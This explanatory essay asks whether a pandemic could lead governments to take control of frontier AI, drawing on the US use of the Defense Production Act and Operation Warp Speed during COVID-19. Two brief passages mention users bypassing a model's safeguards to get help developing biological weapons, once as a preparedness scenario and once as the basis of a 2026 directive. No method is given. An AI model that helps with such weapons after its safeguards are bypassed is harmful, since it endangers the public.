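# Could a pandemic lead governments to take control of frontier AI?

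## What would state control of AI mean, and why might a pandemic bring it about?

State control of artificial intelligence (AI) is any arrangement in which a government, rather than the company behind an AI system, decides how people build or use that system. It can range from asking for a company's test results to owning the company. Debate mostly concerns war, cyberattacks and the rivalry between the United States and China, but a severe pandemic would also raise the question of state control. During COVID-19, the US government directed private makers of medical supplies under the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry in the name of national defense. Baker (2021) concluded in *A DPA for the 21st Century*, a policy brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, that the law also covers AI.

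### The companies, the chips and the weights

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Only a handful of companies build them, largely because compute is expensive. Compute means the chips and data centres that train and run AI models, and the processing time they supply. The compute estimates below, for five leading developers, come from *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. They are measured in H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip.

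| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (H100 equivalents) | 90% range | Whose hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Nearly all rented from cloud companies |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Its parent, Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Nearly all rented from cloud companies |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Its parent, Meta |
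| SpaceXAI (earlier xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Its own data centres |

The last column matters because an order to seize chips would often go to a cloud company rather than the model's developer. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. Epoch AI also estimates that the five developers in the table probably used less than half of the world's AI compute between them, so a government short of processing power could seek it elsewhere.

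*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains why chips are unusually easy for a state to take control of. Large clusters fill industrial buildings that need permits, cooling and a great deal of electricity, so officials can find them. Inspectors can count the chips and measure their speed. Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by disconnecting it, and two users cannot have the same processing time at once. A few firms also dominate key steps in making the most advanced chips.

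Outsiders can already locate many AI data centres. Epoch AI has used satellite images and permits to map 96 of them, with more of the large ones in the United States than in any other country. The biggest by compute, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, holds the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s. The map is incomplete. In September 2026, when it had 86 sites, it covered an estimated 44% of global AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Other public listings vary in completeness and accuracy, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Satellite images also don't show what the computers are running. To find that out, officials need the owner's records, and the Defense Production Act (DPA) lets them survey industry, with subpoenas if necessary.

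Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run it. A single copy may need only a few dozen chips, though serving the public takes thousands. A government with access to the weights can copy them without moving any hardware, but it cannot easily ensure that no other copies exist. Algorithms and data are also easy to copy and hard to contain. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* cites the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Compute is therefore the better target for a state that wants to ration AI or take it away, while weights are the better target for a state that wants to use a company's model.

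Companies have their own reason to accept state involvement. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a finding by the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, that it may be impossible to stop determined foreign states from stealing model weights without government help.

### A ladder of control

Many steps lie between leaving a company alone and owning it. From lightest to heaviest:

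1. Demands for information. The company must report, and decides everything else itself. Example: in October 2023 President Biden ordered US developers to tell the government when they trained very large models and to share their safety-test results. President Trump reversed the order in January 2025.
2. First place in the queue. Under the DPA a company must fill a "rated order" from the government before its other orders. Example: in the second half of 2020 the government used this power eighteen times to steer raw materials to makers of COVID-19 vaccines and treatments, as Baker recounts.
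3. Allocation of compute. The government decides who receives a scarce resource, and on what conditions. AI offers no example yet; one would be an order that cloud companies set aside a share of their chips for vaccine research.
4. Orders about what to build, release or withhold. Example: on 12 June 2026 the US government barred all foreign nationals from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The developer then shut both off for every customer in order to comply, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order came from the Commerce Department, as Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*, reported, and the restriction proved temporary.
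5. Shares in the company. Example: in June 2026 President Trump said that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026).
6. Seizure. The government may commandeer a company's property or services, which means taking over their use by order, usually with payment and without taking title. Or it may nationalize the company, which transfers the whole or a controlling share to the state. Example: a statute that moved a controlling share of OpenAI to the US Treasury. The United States has passed no such law.

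The fifth rung has only been discussed. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had floated the idea of leading AI companies giving US sovereign funds 5% of their equity. Such ideas were still proposals in late October 2026, when Hornstein, in *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds*, expected some public pension plans to profit from AI long before any of these proposals was carried out.

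The order of the ladder is approximate. A 5% holding ranks above the June directive but would give a government less say over a model than the directive did. A middle rung can also have nearly the same effect as the top one. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that if the president used the DPA to reserve enough compute for a government project, nobody else could train a frontier model, and the state would have something close to nationalization without owning anything. It is disputed whether the law would allow this, especially without Congress or the courts.

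Governments may also climb the ladder in a different order. The Cairo Review's mid-2026 essay *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* treats seizure as the far end of a continuum. It predicts that Washington will begin with visibility into what the companies are doing, then set conditions on training and release, and only then move to government-directed capacity and priority access to hardware. A government worried about security would follow that order, but one fighting a disease would more likely start with supply, as the US government did in 2020, and so enter the ladder at the queue or at allocation.

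### From outbreak to order

A pandemic might lead to state control of AI in four steps: a dangerous disease breaks out, the government declares an emergency, legal powers over industry become available, and officials use those powers on AI companies. During COVID-19, the United States went through the first three steps within months, but officials used the powers on makers of medical goods instead of AI companies.

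The main clause of the DPA depends on what the president considers necessary or appropriate for national defense, not on a public health emergency declaration. In US law, that declaration is a formal determination by the health secretary under section 319 of the Public Health Service Act. By Baker's figure, the Department of Defense alone uses the DPA's priority and allocation provisions more than 300,000 times a year, and nearly all of those uses have nothing to do with disease. Under this law at least, an outbreak would give the government an urgent, public reason to act more than it would give it new legal authority.

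Even if a government already has the power to intervene, it is doubtful that it would use it on AI companies. In 2020 the need for masks and gowns was plain to everyone, and the president had invoked the DPA by April. Yet in mid-July CNN reported that the administration was still using it sparingly while health workers went short. Baker concludes that the government never used the law to full effect during 2020, and he thinks its reputation as a "commandeering" statute is misleading because most of its tools are milder. If officials hesitated over masks, they would need a strong reason to act against some of the largest companies in the country. Depending on the emergency, they might want something that AI companies have, or they might fear it.

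### Three kinds of emergency

In a natural pandemic, AI matters because it may help with the response, for instance in the search for drugs. A government that needs this help has reason to seek priority access to AI and control over how it is allocated, but almost no reason to take ownership of it. The companies might also offer their help before anyone ordered it, which would leave little need for compulsion.

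An engineered pandemic starts from a pathogen that someone deliberately made or altered. If investigators find no sign that AI was used, the government needs the same help as in a natural pandemic, but it also has to consider what tools the next attacker might use. One such tool is a model that can explain laboratory methods. This risk makes it easier to defend demands for information and limits on what models may answer, although the case for them rests on precaution rather than on anything a company did.

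*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) uses three scenarios to test the US government's readiness. In one, users get around the safeguards of a publicly released model and use it to develop biological weapons. (Safeguards are the training, filters and usage terms that stop a model from helping with harmful tasks.) If a model helped with an attack in this way, the obvious response would be to order the developer to withdraw it. But if the developer had published the weights, the order would not affect copies that other people already held. The Cairo Review lists a catastrophic biological incident, but not an ordinary pandemic, among the few conditions that could lead to outright nationalization.

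A government may not know at first which of these it faces. The dispute over the origin of COVID-19 went on for years, and proof that a model helped an attacker could depend on chat records that only the company has. Officials might act on suspicion and learn later that they were wrong. They might also have to improvise. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues were still urging the government to write formal plans for AI emergencies, including what would trigger them.

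The distinction also limits what we can learn from COVID-19. The US government treated the industrial side of that pandemic as a supply problem, so its response is a fair guide to a natural pandemic but a poor guide to how a government would treat a company whose product had helped to kill people.

### The counterfactual test

Governments are gaining control over AI developers with no pandemic under way, through measures such as the 2023 reporting order and the June 2026 directive. Ackerman (2026) calls for nationalization in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, likening AI to a weapon of mass destruction and citing worries about jobs and freedom. Adam Thierer opposes such plans. His paper for the R Street Institute, *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), lists the usual arguments for state control, which are safety, security, job protection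 and the sharing of wealth, but does not include disease. The Cairo Review argues that "soft nationalization" has already begun in the United States, with companies staying private but increasingly operating like regulated strategic infrastructure.

So a measure taken during a pandemic was not necessarily taken because of it. The pandemic's effect on state control is the difference between the control a government holds and the control it would have held on the same date had the outbreak never happened.

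An order for cloud companies to reserve chips for vaccine research would pass this test easily, because a government would probably have no reason to issue it if nobody were ill. An order to withhold a model with dangerous biological skills is a harder case, because the government could presumably issue one in a year without an outbreak. The June directive rested on national security authorities and, as Anthropic understood it, on a way to bypass one model's safeguards. Worry about biology had already shaped the 2023 order, which applied to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations but set the threshold a thousand times lower, at 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Government shares in the companies look like the weakest case, since the arguments for them concern who profits from AI.

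If an outbreak brings a release order two years early, that is a real effect, but a smaller one than causing an order that would otherwise never have come. The baseline is also changing. The more control a government has before the outbreak, the less a pandemic can add, and the better prepared the government is to use the control it has. A pandemic could even leave a government with less control than it would otherwise have had, because officials dealing with full hospitals have little time for AI policy, and a government that depends on a company's models in a crisis may hesitate to confront that company.

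## What did the US government force companies to do during COVID-19?

The US government used less compulsion on companies during COVID-19 than the president's language suggested. It made manufacturers fill federal orders ahead of others, restricted exports of protective equipment, and made two importers sell it their masks. It got most other things by paying or applying pressure. The compulsory powers came from Title I of the Defense Production Act, which covers rated orders and allocation. Title III instead lets the government lend to a company, promise to buy its output, or install equipment in its factory.

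### Three weeks without an order

Before the government can use Title I to control how a material is distributed in the civilian market, the president must find that the material is scarce and essential to national defense, and that there is no other workable way to meet the need. President Trump made that finding for medical resources, including protective equipment and ventilators, on 18 March 2020. But his executive order did not require any company to do anything, as Goitein (2020) pointed out in *Emergency Powers, Real and Imagined*. The order gave the president's powers to the health secretary, Alex Azar, to use as he saw fit. A second order on 23 March gave Azar the power to stop hoarding and profiteering.

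On 24 March the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) said on CNN that the administration would use the law to speed up production of 60,000 test kits and 500 million masks. That evening Trump said this would not be necessary, and FEMA took the statement back. Trump had already likened the law to nationalization, but Goitein finds it more plausible that he was reluctant because the US Chamber of Commerce was lobbying against the law's use, arguing that it would tie companies up in red tape.

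Inexperience probably played a part too. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the early months of the pandemic in *Defense Production Act* (2020). It found that only three of 20 contracting officers at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had used the Title I powers before. Officials had rehearsed a pandemic in 2019 and were unsure afterwards how the law applied to medical shortages. HHS had not acted on the resulting recommendations by the time the virus arrived.

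### General Motors

On 27 March Trump directed Azar to use the Defense Production Act on General Motors (GM). The same day he demanded on Twitter that GM reopen its plant in Lordstown, Ohio, or another plant, and start making ventilators. GM had been working voluntarily with Ventec Life Systems, a ventilator maker, since 20 March, according to Gardner Business Media's *GM Inks $490 Million Ventilator Contract Under Defense Production Act*. The two companies chose a GM plant in Kokomo, Indiana.

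On 8 April, HHS announced a contract for GM to deliver 30,000 ventilators to the federal stockpile for $489.4 million, with 6,132 due by 1 June and the rest by the end of August, according to CollisionWeek's *U.S. Announces Contract with General Motors for 30,000 Ventilators* (2020). That came to about $16,300 each. According to Today's Medical Developments' *GM wins $489 million ventilator contract*, a distributor had charged the Department of Veterans Affairs $16,800 for the same device a year earlier, and GM said it would build the ventilators at cost.

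The rating bound GM, and Michigan Public (2020) reported that it could also require suppliers to sell parts to GM. The outlet also reported that GM had already said it would build ventilators with or without an order. The contract GM signed was consistent with the talks it had been holding before Trump's announcement. So the government essentially bought the ventilators, and any compulsion probably fell more on GM's suppliers than on GM.

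The contract was one of nine rated contracts for about 181,000 ventilators, initially worth $2.3 billion in total. General Electric, working with Ford, was to supply 50,000 by 13 July, according to the American Hospital Association's *HHS adds ventilator deal with GE*. HHS later reduced the quantities in two of the contracts because demand had fallen, but it did not give GAO the new figures. Officials said most of the ventilators had arrived by the end of September 2020.

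### Masks and the export ban

Following a White House memorandum of 2 April, FEMA placed four rated orders with 3M between 16 and 28 April for N95 respirators, close-fitting masks that filter fine particles, according to the Congressional Research Service's briefing *COVID-19*. The government paid for the masks, as it did for the ventilators. But respirators were short everywhere, so putting the federal government first probably made another customer wait.

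By the end of September, HHS and FEMA had placed 12 rated respirator orders with five suppliers, for about 889 million masks costing $623.5 million. Deliveries took much longer. FEMA had received 166.5 million of its share by 10 September, and it did not expect the supply of medical N95s to meet demand until January 2021.

A rated order gives a buyer priority but does not increase supply. At one point more than ten companies with rated contracts were competing for the same meltblown fabric, a filter material used in respirators and ventilators, and HHS had to help them find other suppliers. Investment did more to raise output. US production of N95s rose from about 46 million a month in March 2020 to 281 million by May 2021, according to GAO's *COVID-19* (2021). Four expansion projects that received federal money added just over 50 million a month, or roughly a fifth of the increase. Manufacturers'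 own investments contributed to the rest.

The export restrictions were the clearest case of compulsion. On 3 April 2020, Trump ordered that scarce protective equipment be kept for domestic use. A week later, FEMA issued an allocation order to stop companies diverting it abroad, with exemptions added later. HHS also used an allocation order in April to make two US companies sell the department face masks they had imported, according to GAO's June 2025 audit, *Defense Production Act*.

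Allocation orders are very rare. GAO found no others from fiscal year 2018 to 2024, and FEMA officials said this one was the first that the United States had ever applied to finished products. *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (Neenan and Nicastro, 2023) says that no president had used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War, but its source is a government report on 2017.

### The meat plants

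By late April, outbreaks among workers had slowed or closed several large slaughterhouses. On 28 April Trump signed *Executive Order 13917* (Federal Register, 2020), which declared meat and poultry scarce and essential. It instructed the agriculture secretary, Sonny Perdue, to "take all appropriate action" to keep processors running in line with federal health guidance.

On a plain reading, the executive order does not require any plant to stay open and only authorizes Perdue to act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Order on the Food Supply Chain and the Defense Production Act* (2020). *Lest We Forget* (Enger, 2025), a law review article, instead treats it as an order that compelled plants to operate. In letters on 5 May, Perdue told companies and state governors that plants should stay open or reopen, and warned of further action under the law if necessary. On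 8 May he announced that 14 major plants were reopening, and on 9 June that the industry was running at more than 95% of the previous year's level.

He seems never to have carried out the threat. The government bought no meat under the order. The Department of Agriculture reported no rated orders between 2018 and 2024, and the only allocation order in those years concerned medical goods.

The order put pressure mainly on states and workers. An expert quoted in Roll Call's *Trump order on meatpackers raises questions about its effect* (2020) expected it to intimidate states that might otherwise close plants. According to a congressional report quoted in the Food & Environment Reporting Network's *Meatpackers drafted Trump order on meat plants during Covid-19*, many companies then acted as if the order overrode local health rules, although it did not. The law could not make anyone go to work,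 because Title I excludes employment contracts. That limit would matter in any industry that depends on scarce staff.

Smithfield and Tyson proposed the order themselves, and Tyson's legal department wrote a draft, according to *Now to Get Rid of Those Pesky Health Departments!* (2022), a report by staff of the Democratic-led House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, who had access to the industry's emails. The final order adopted the draft's themes and legal basis. The companies wanted protection from local health departments and from lawsuits over sick workers, and Trump said on the day he signed that the order would solve their liability problems. That was doubtful, because the law shields companies from liability for acts that result from complying with an order, but whether this covers injury claims is unsettled.

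The case for an emergency was also weaker than the companies claimed. Smithfield's chief executive warned publicly that closing one of its plants was pushing the country close to a meat shortage. Three days later, he asked industry representatives to announce that there was plenty of meat, enough to export.

More than 59,000 workers at the five largest companies caught the virus in the first year of the pandemic, and at least 269 died. These totals include cases and deaths from the weeks before the order, and some plants would surely have reopened without it, so they do not measure the order's effect. Enger argues that the government could have kept the plants open and still enforced masks, barriers and other protections.

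### Tests and supplies under Biden

Two orders that President Biden signed in January 2021 gave instructions to officials rather than to companies. One created a COVID-19 response coordinator. The other told agencies to assess the country's medical supplies and plan for making more of them in the United States.

Agencies kept placing rated orders, but placed fewer, and none were for the masks and ventilators that had dominated orders in the spring of 2020. GAO counted 73 rated orders in total up to September 2021.

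| What the rated orders covered | March–December 2020 | January–September 2021 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respirators, ventilators and similar equipment | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Vaccine supplies such as syringes and vials | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Vaccines and treatments | 14 | 3 | 17 |
| Tests | 7 | 4 | 11 |
| All | 58 | 15 | 73 |

For tests, funding mattered more than compulsion. Under Presidents Trump and Biden, the government spent about $1.8 billion on 30 projects to expand production of testing materials, more than it spent expanding any other kind of supply. The Biden administration also planned beyond the current outbreak. Between May and September 2021, agencies started ten projects to make nitrile gloves and their raw materials in the United States, which was still importing nearly all of its supply. They expected the factories to reach full output by September 2024.

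### How much money went through the law?

Testing and gloves were part of a programme of 60 projects to expand domestic production, worth about $3.1 billion by September 2021. Only six, worth about $200 million, used Title III of the Defense Production Act. The government used different contracting authority for the other 54, so most of the factory-building that people associate with the Act happened outside it.

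In March 2020, Congress gave the Department of Defense $1 billion to spend under Title III in response to COVID-19. The department announced in April that $750 million would go to health resources, but only about $200 million did. Another $100 million supported a loan programme, and the department used the rest to help defense companies in financial distress.

HHS also placed few rated orders, just 82 between fiscal years 2018 and 2024, out of more than 2.5 million across the government. The early counts are hard to check. When GAO searched the federal procurement database in 2020, only four of the 25 rated medical contracts it knew of were marked as rated.

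### Too timid, or too obliging?

Scholars have criticized this use of the law. Goitein, who works on emergency powers at the Brennan Center for Justice, argues that Trump talked about sweeping authority but barely used the powers he had, and asks whether a president can abuse emergency powers by not using them. Enger also criticizes the delay, but adds that when the administration did act forcefully, it helped meatpacking companies at their workers' expense.

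Goitein's criticism that the government was slow to use the Defense Production Act is well supported for the spring of 2020. On 6 March, nine senators asked Trump to use the law, but HHS did not announce its first rated ventilator contract until 8 April. However, Goitein was writing in early July 2020, and more than half of the 73 rated orders came later. Unwillingness also does not explain all of the delay, because few officials knew how to use the law.

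A related claim is that the government got companies to comply mainly by threatening them. This fits the meat plants, which reopened after a round of letters. It is hard to show for General Motors, because the company was already preparing for production. Trump had complained that GM was moving too slowly and asking too much, and his order may have sped up the deal. With 3M and the export ban, the government went beyond threats and issued binding orders.

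The argument that emergency powers helped the companies they were used on is strongest for meat, where the companies helped write the government's order. It also applies, to a lesser degree, to ordinary rated orders. Most of the company representatives GAO interviewed said the ratings helped them get materials. Of six companies that received money to expand, five said it let them grow faster than they could have alone, and three said they would not have invested without it. But these companies benefited from the powers, while companies with lower-priority orders lost out. One vaccine maker warned that ratings could reduce supplies for other medicines, such as the seasonal flu vaccine.

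The government acted against the commercial interests of the two importers who had to sell their masks and the companies that lost export sales. In both cases, hospitals were visibly short of the goods. Otherwise, the government did roughly what business wanted, both when it held back in March and when it stepped in for the meatpackers in April. If it treated AI developers as it treated General Motors, they could expect a priority contract on terms they had largely negotiated.

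### What the government never did

The government did not nationalize any manufacturer or put officials in charge of one. General Motors and the meatpackers kept control of their plants. Companies that took federal money for new machinery ran it themselves, as did the vaccine makers. The Defense Production Act would not have authorized a takeover in any case. Neenan and Nicastro recount that the original 1950 act included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953.

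The government did take goods. Prosecutors charged several people with hoarding, and in one case the authorities seized more than 100,000 face masks. In April 2020 hospitals complained that federal officials were seizing supplies meant for them. The two mask importers also lost their shipments, but they lost them as sellers.

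## How did Operation Warp Speed steer vaccine makers without owning them?

Operation Warp Speed was the US programme that paid private companies to develop and make COVID-19 vaccines, and coordinated their work. The government announced it on 15 May 2020, with a goal of 300 million doses, the first by January 2021. It took no shares in the companies and did not own the main patents behind the vaccines. Its influence came mostly from funding, so it had less influence over companies that could do without it.

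### Command and budget

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and the Department of Defense ran Operation Warp Speed together. HHS had the scientists and the drug regulator but lacked the contracting staff and logistics, which the military supplied. Moncef Slaoui, a former vaccine executive, and General Gustave Perna led the programme. According to *Can Operation Warp Speed Serve as a Model for Accelerating Innovations*, an economic study by D'Souza and Snyder, the leaders' direct access to the White House helped them decide quickly. The study also warns that they spent the programme's money with fewer of the usual checks against waste and fraud.

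D'Souza and Snyder put the total cost of Operation Warp Speed at about $18 billion. Around $10 billion came from emergency funding that Congress passed in March 2020. Officials moved much of the rest from other health budgets, including $6 billion meant for protective equipment and ventilators. GAO counted at least $20 billion in commitments by mid-March 2021. By then the Biden administration had dropped the programme's name but kept it running.

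### Six vaccines of three types

The programme backed six vaccines. Two used mRNA, a genetic instruction that makes the body's cells produce a piece of the virus. Two used a harmless virus to deliver such an instruction, and two contained pieces of viral protein. No regulator had licensed an mRNA vaccine before, and some scientists doubted the method would work.

Including an mRNA vaccine still made sense statistically. D'Souza and Snyder describe a model in which the four most promising vaccines in development each had a 29% chance of success. If the outcomes were independent, the chance that at least one would work was 1 − (1 − 0.29)⁴, or 75%. But three of the four used the same older method, so a single flaw could make all three fail, which lowered the chance to 63%. Replacing one of the three with an mRNA vaccine raised it to 66%, even though the mRNA vaccine's own chance was just 22%.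 A gain of three percentage points is very valuable when a pandemic is costing trillions of dollars.

### Paying before the results were in

Vaccine makers normally wait for approval before they build large-scale production, because a failed vaccine would make the investment worthless. Under Warp Speed, the government paid most of them to start during trials. D'Souza and Snyder cite an estimate that this spared the United States about $390 billion in harm if it made the doses available three months sooner.

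Officials gave vaccine makers practical help as well as money. Army engineers oversaw construction at vaccine plants, and the State Department sped up visas for foreign technicians, according to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021). The programme also requested 16 military staff to do quality control at two sites until the companies could hire their own. Even so, by the end of January 2021 the companies had released only 63.7 million doses, about a fifth of the goal.

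The government also promised to buy doses before anyone knew whether they worked. Economists call this pull funding, because companies are paid only if they succeed. Push funding covers development costs whether or not the vaccine works. D'Souza and Snyder use an example to show why a government might want both. Suppose five companies each need $1 billion to develop a vaccine, and their chances of success are 50%, 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. The company with a 10% chance will only try if success pays $10 billion, and a uniform prize has to pay every winner that much. On average 1.5 of the five succeed, so the prize costs $15 billion. Covering everyone's costs in advance takes only $5 billion, but gives the companies little reason to finish the vaccine or to be honest about their expenses. If the government pays 85% of the costs in advance and uses a prize for the rest, the expected bill is $6.5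 billion and companies still lose money if they fail.

These were the first production deals with each company, from GAO's April 2021 review:

| Company | Vaccine type | Date of deal | Value, for 100 million doses | US authorization by 27 March 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer (with BioNTech) | mRNA | July 2020 | $1.95 billion | 11 December 2020 |
| Sanofi (with GSK) | Protein | July 2020 | $1.8 billion | None |
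| Novavax | Protein | July 2020 | $1.6 billion | None |
| Moderna | mRNA | August 2020 | $1.2 billion | 18 December 2020 |
| Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) | Viral vector | August 2020 | $1 billion | 27 February 2021 |
| AstraZeneca | Viral vector | October 2020 | $1.2 billion | None |

Some of these deals, including Pfizer's, were "other transaction agreements", which bypass parts of the normal federal procurement rules. They are quicker to sign and leave more of the terms open to negotiation, which can help a company in a strong bargaining position as much as it helps the government.

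### Priority and immunity

The vaccine makers also received priority ratings under the DPA, as mask and ventilator makers had earlier. Navy Captain Brian Durant, who led the programme's manufacturing work, compared the ratings to "head-of-the-line" privileges in an article by the military news service DVIDS.

All six companies had ratings by the spring of 2021, but officials did not grant Pfizer one when it asked in the autumn of 2020, reportedly because they feared it would compete with the other vaccine makers for supplies (FreightWaves, *US removes Defense Production Act ratings for some vaccines*). That December Pfizer cut its production targets, largely because it was short of raw materials. In February 2021 the Biden administration gave it priority access to filling pumps and filtration equipment (WilmerHale, 2021). The White House said this helped Pfizer plan for 200 million doses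 by May. The administration also used the DPA to equip Merck's plants to make the vaccine of its rival Johnson & Johnson, and to give Merck priority for ingredients (Michigan Public, 2021).

The last incentive was protection from lawsuits. Under the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness (PREP) Act of 2005, the health secretary can shield those who make, distribute or administer emergency medical products from most claims over injuries. Alex Azar, then health secretary, issued a declaration granting this protection for COVID-19 products in March 2020. The protection did not cover wilful misconduct, and people with serious injuries could apply to a federal compensation fund.

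### Moderna and Pfizer

Moderna and Pfizer made similar vaccines, but the government was much more closely involved with Moderna.

| | Moderna | Pfizer |
|---|---|---|
| US money for development | $430 million in April 2020 | None |
| Price of the first 100 million doses | $12.25 each, plus $3 if authorized by 31 January 2021 | $19.50 each |
| When the government paid | As the company met production milestones, even before authorization | On delivery, after authorization |
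| Federal officials inside plants | Yes | No |
| Duty to license the vaccine to another maker if the company abandoned it | Yes | No |
| Who made the vaccine | Outside contractors | Pfizer itself |

Government scientists had also contributed to Moderna's vaccine, and a military research agency had given the company a grant of up to $24.6 million in 2013 to develop its mRNA technology.

D'Souza and Snyder presume that Pfizer turned down development money to keep the government from making claims on its intellectual property. Pfizer could afford to do without the money, while Moderna was a small company that might have struggled to raise enough for large trials and factories. Defense officials told GAO that they could not get the licensing clause into Pfizer's agreement because the government had played no part in developing the vaccine.

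Even with Moderna, the government's rights were limited. If the company went bankrupt or made a business decision to stop production, the licensing clause let another manufacturer make the vaccine, but only for sale to the government. The clause did not apply if Moderna had quality problems or raised its price, or if officials wanted a second company to make more. The government received technical data from the production process, but not the formula or the know-how to make the vaccine. Defense officials doubted that transferring the technology would always be worth the time, since buying a different vaccine might be better.

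The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized the two vaccines a week apart, and by April 2021 the government had ordered 300 million doses of each. So the closer federal involvement made no obvious difference to the outcome. But a comparison of only two companies is weak evidence, and Moderna might have taken much longer without federal money.

Moderna's vaccine was not clearly cheaper than Pfizer's at first. Moderna qualified for the $3 bonus, which brought its price to $15.25 per dose. The April development award adds another $4.30 per dose if spread over the first 100 million, and the total of $19.55 is almost exactly what Pfizer charged. *How to Replicate the Success of Operation Warp Speed* (Robertson and Wu, 2023) also reports a later increase of $472 million for Moderna's trials, which would bring the total to about $24. Later doses from Moderna cost $16.50. The government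 took on more of the risk of failure with Moderna and got a closer view of the work. It would have owed Pfizer nothing for a vaccine that failed.

### Who went to the back of the queue

The priority system most clearly hurt a company outside the programme, Horizon Therapeutics. Horizon sold Tepezza, the only approved drug for thyroid eye disease, which can damage sight, and relied on a contractor, Catalent, to make it. Bloomberg's *Horizon Falls as U.S. Vaccine Production Crunch Hits Drug Supply* reported that Tepezza lost its production slots at Catalent in December 2020 because of the government's vaccine orders. S&P Global reported that the capacity went to Moderna's vaccine.

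About 2,000 patients may have gone without the drug for more than four months, according to CIDRAP's *Eye disease drug to resupply after COVID-related disruption*. One of them, Vicki Grant of Minnesota, had received six of her eight doses before the shortage. By the end of March 2021 her vision was blurring again and she had stopped driving on freeways.

The effects abroad are harder to establish. Adar Poonawalla, head of the Serum Institute of India, which was making the AstraZeneca and Novavax vaccines, blamed the DPA for shortages and asked the United States to lift what he called an embargo on raw materials. Chad Bown, a trade economist, instead blamed a worldwide lack of supplies. He and a colleague found that US shipments of vaccine supplies to the institute had been rising despite the ratings. That makes an outright embargo implausible, but the ratings may still have reduced how much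 the institute received. By mid-2021 the US government had removed the ratings for AstraZeneca, Novavax and Sanofi, and Novavax welcomed the change.

### The two-month rule

The FDA sped up its own work for the programme. It once turned a letter into formal guidance in two weeks, a process that usually takes a year, and it let companies run some stages of testing at the same time. But it would not shorten the safety follow-up. In the summer of 2020 it told companies to follow at least half of their trial participants for at least two months after the last dose before asking for emergency authorization. The agency chose that period after reviewing when side effects usually appear.

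President Trump wanted a vaccine before the election on 3 November, and the two-month rule made that unlikely. The FDA sent its draft guidance to HHS and the White House for approval in September. Stephen Hahn, the FDA commissioner, later told the House Select Subcommittee that officials there had objected to the rule and asked for changes, which he refused to make. On 23 September Mark Meadows, the White House chief of staff, reportedly told him that the White House would not sign off.

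On 6 October the FDA got around the obstacle by publishing the same standard in an appendix to briefing papers for its vaccine advisory committee, a panel of outside experts that meets in public. Hahn told the White House beforehand but did not ask for permission. Meadows then called to say that the formal guidance had been approved. That night Trump called the rules "just another political hit job" on Twitter, as Roll Call's *FDA releases high coronavirus vaccine standards despite White House resistance* (2020) reported.

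This account depends heavily on Hahn, who had a reputation to defend, and on an investigation led by Democrats. Two unnamed officials said at the time that the guidance was under ordinary review and that no one had blocked it, according to GBH's *FDA Releases Long-Awaited COVID-19 Vaccine Guidance* (2020). But Trump had said publicly in September that the White House "may or may not" approve the guidance, and a text message from 18 September shows that FDA staff hoped to publish it on the 23rd. The Associated Press (2020) reported that White House officials argued the standard could delay vaccines unreasonably.

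Pfizer had suggested that it might apply by the end of October, and it applied on 20 November, so the rule probably delayed the application by no more than about three weeks. The rule also gave the FDA a better chance of catching side effects and of persuading a wary public. Krause and Gruber (2020) argued in *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines* that confidence in a vaccine would depend on how rigorous the criteria were, including the length of follow-up.

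The FDA had been less firm on 23 August, a day before the Republican convention, when it authorized blood plasma from recovered patients as a treatment. Senior scientists had questioned the evidence, and Trump had pressed for a decision before the convention. Hahn then overstated the benefit at a White House press conference and apologized the next day.

The vaccine rule had several protections that the plasma decision lacked. Companies had known the standard since the summer, when they were designing their trials. They also supported the rule, even though it restricted them, because they needed the public to trust their product. Nine of them publicly pledged in September to seek authorization only after large trials had shown their vaccines to be safe and effective, and their trade association asked the administration to publish the guidance. The advisory committee would also review each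 vaccine in public. For plasma, the FDA had no large randomized trial to rely on.

### A Warp Speed for AI?

The programme's speed has inspired proposals to copy it in other fields, including AI. *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025), a Washington Examiner article by the economist and AI entrepreneur Sebastien Laye, proposes building an AI researcher that could fit ten years of AI progress into one. The government would define the goal and the tests for it, coordinate computing power, protect the work from foreign spies, manage what the public learned, and fund some ambitious projects in public laboratories and start-ups. Laye considers a new Manhattan Project, run directly by the state, unrealistic because the talent is in private companies. He was certain that his plan would succeed within a year.

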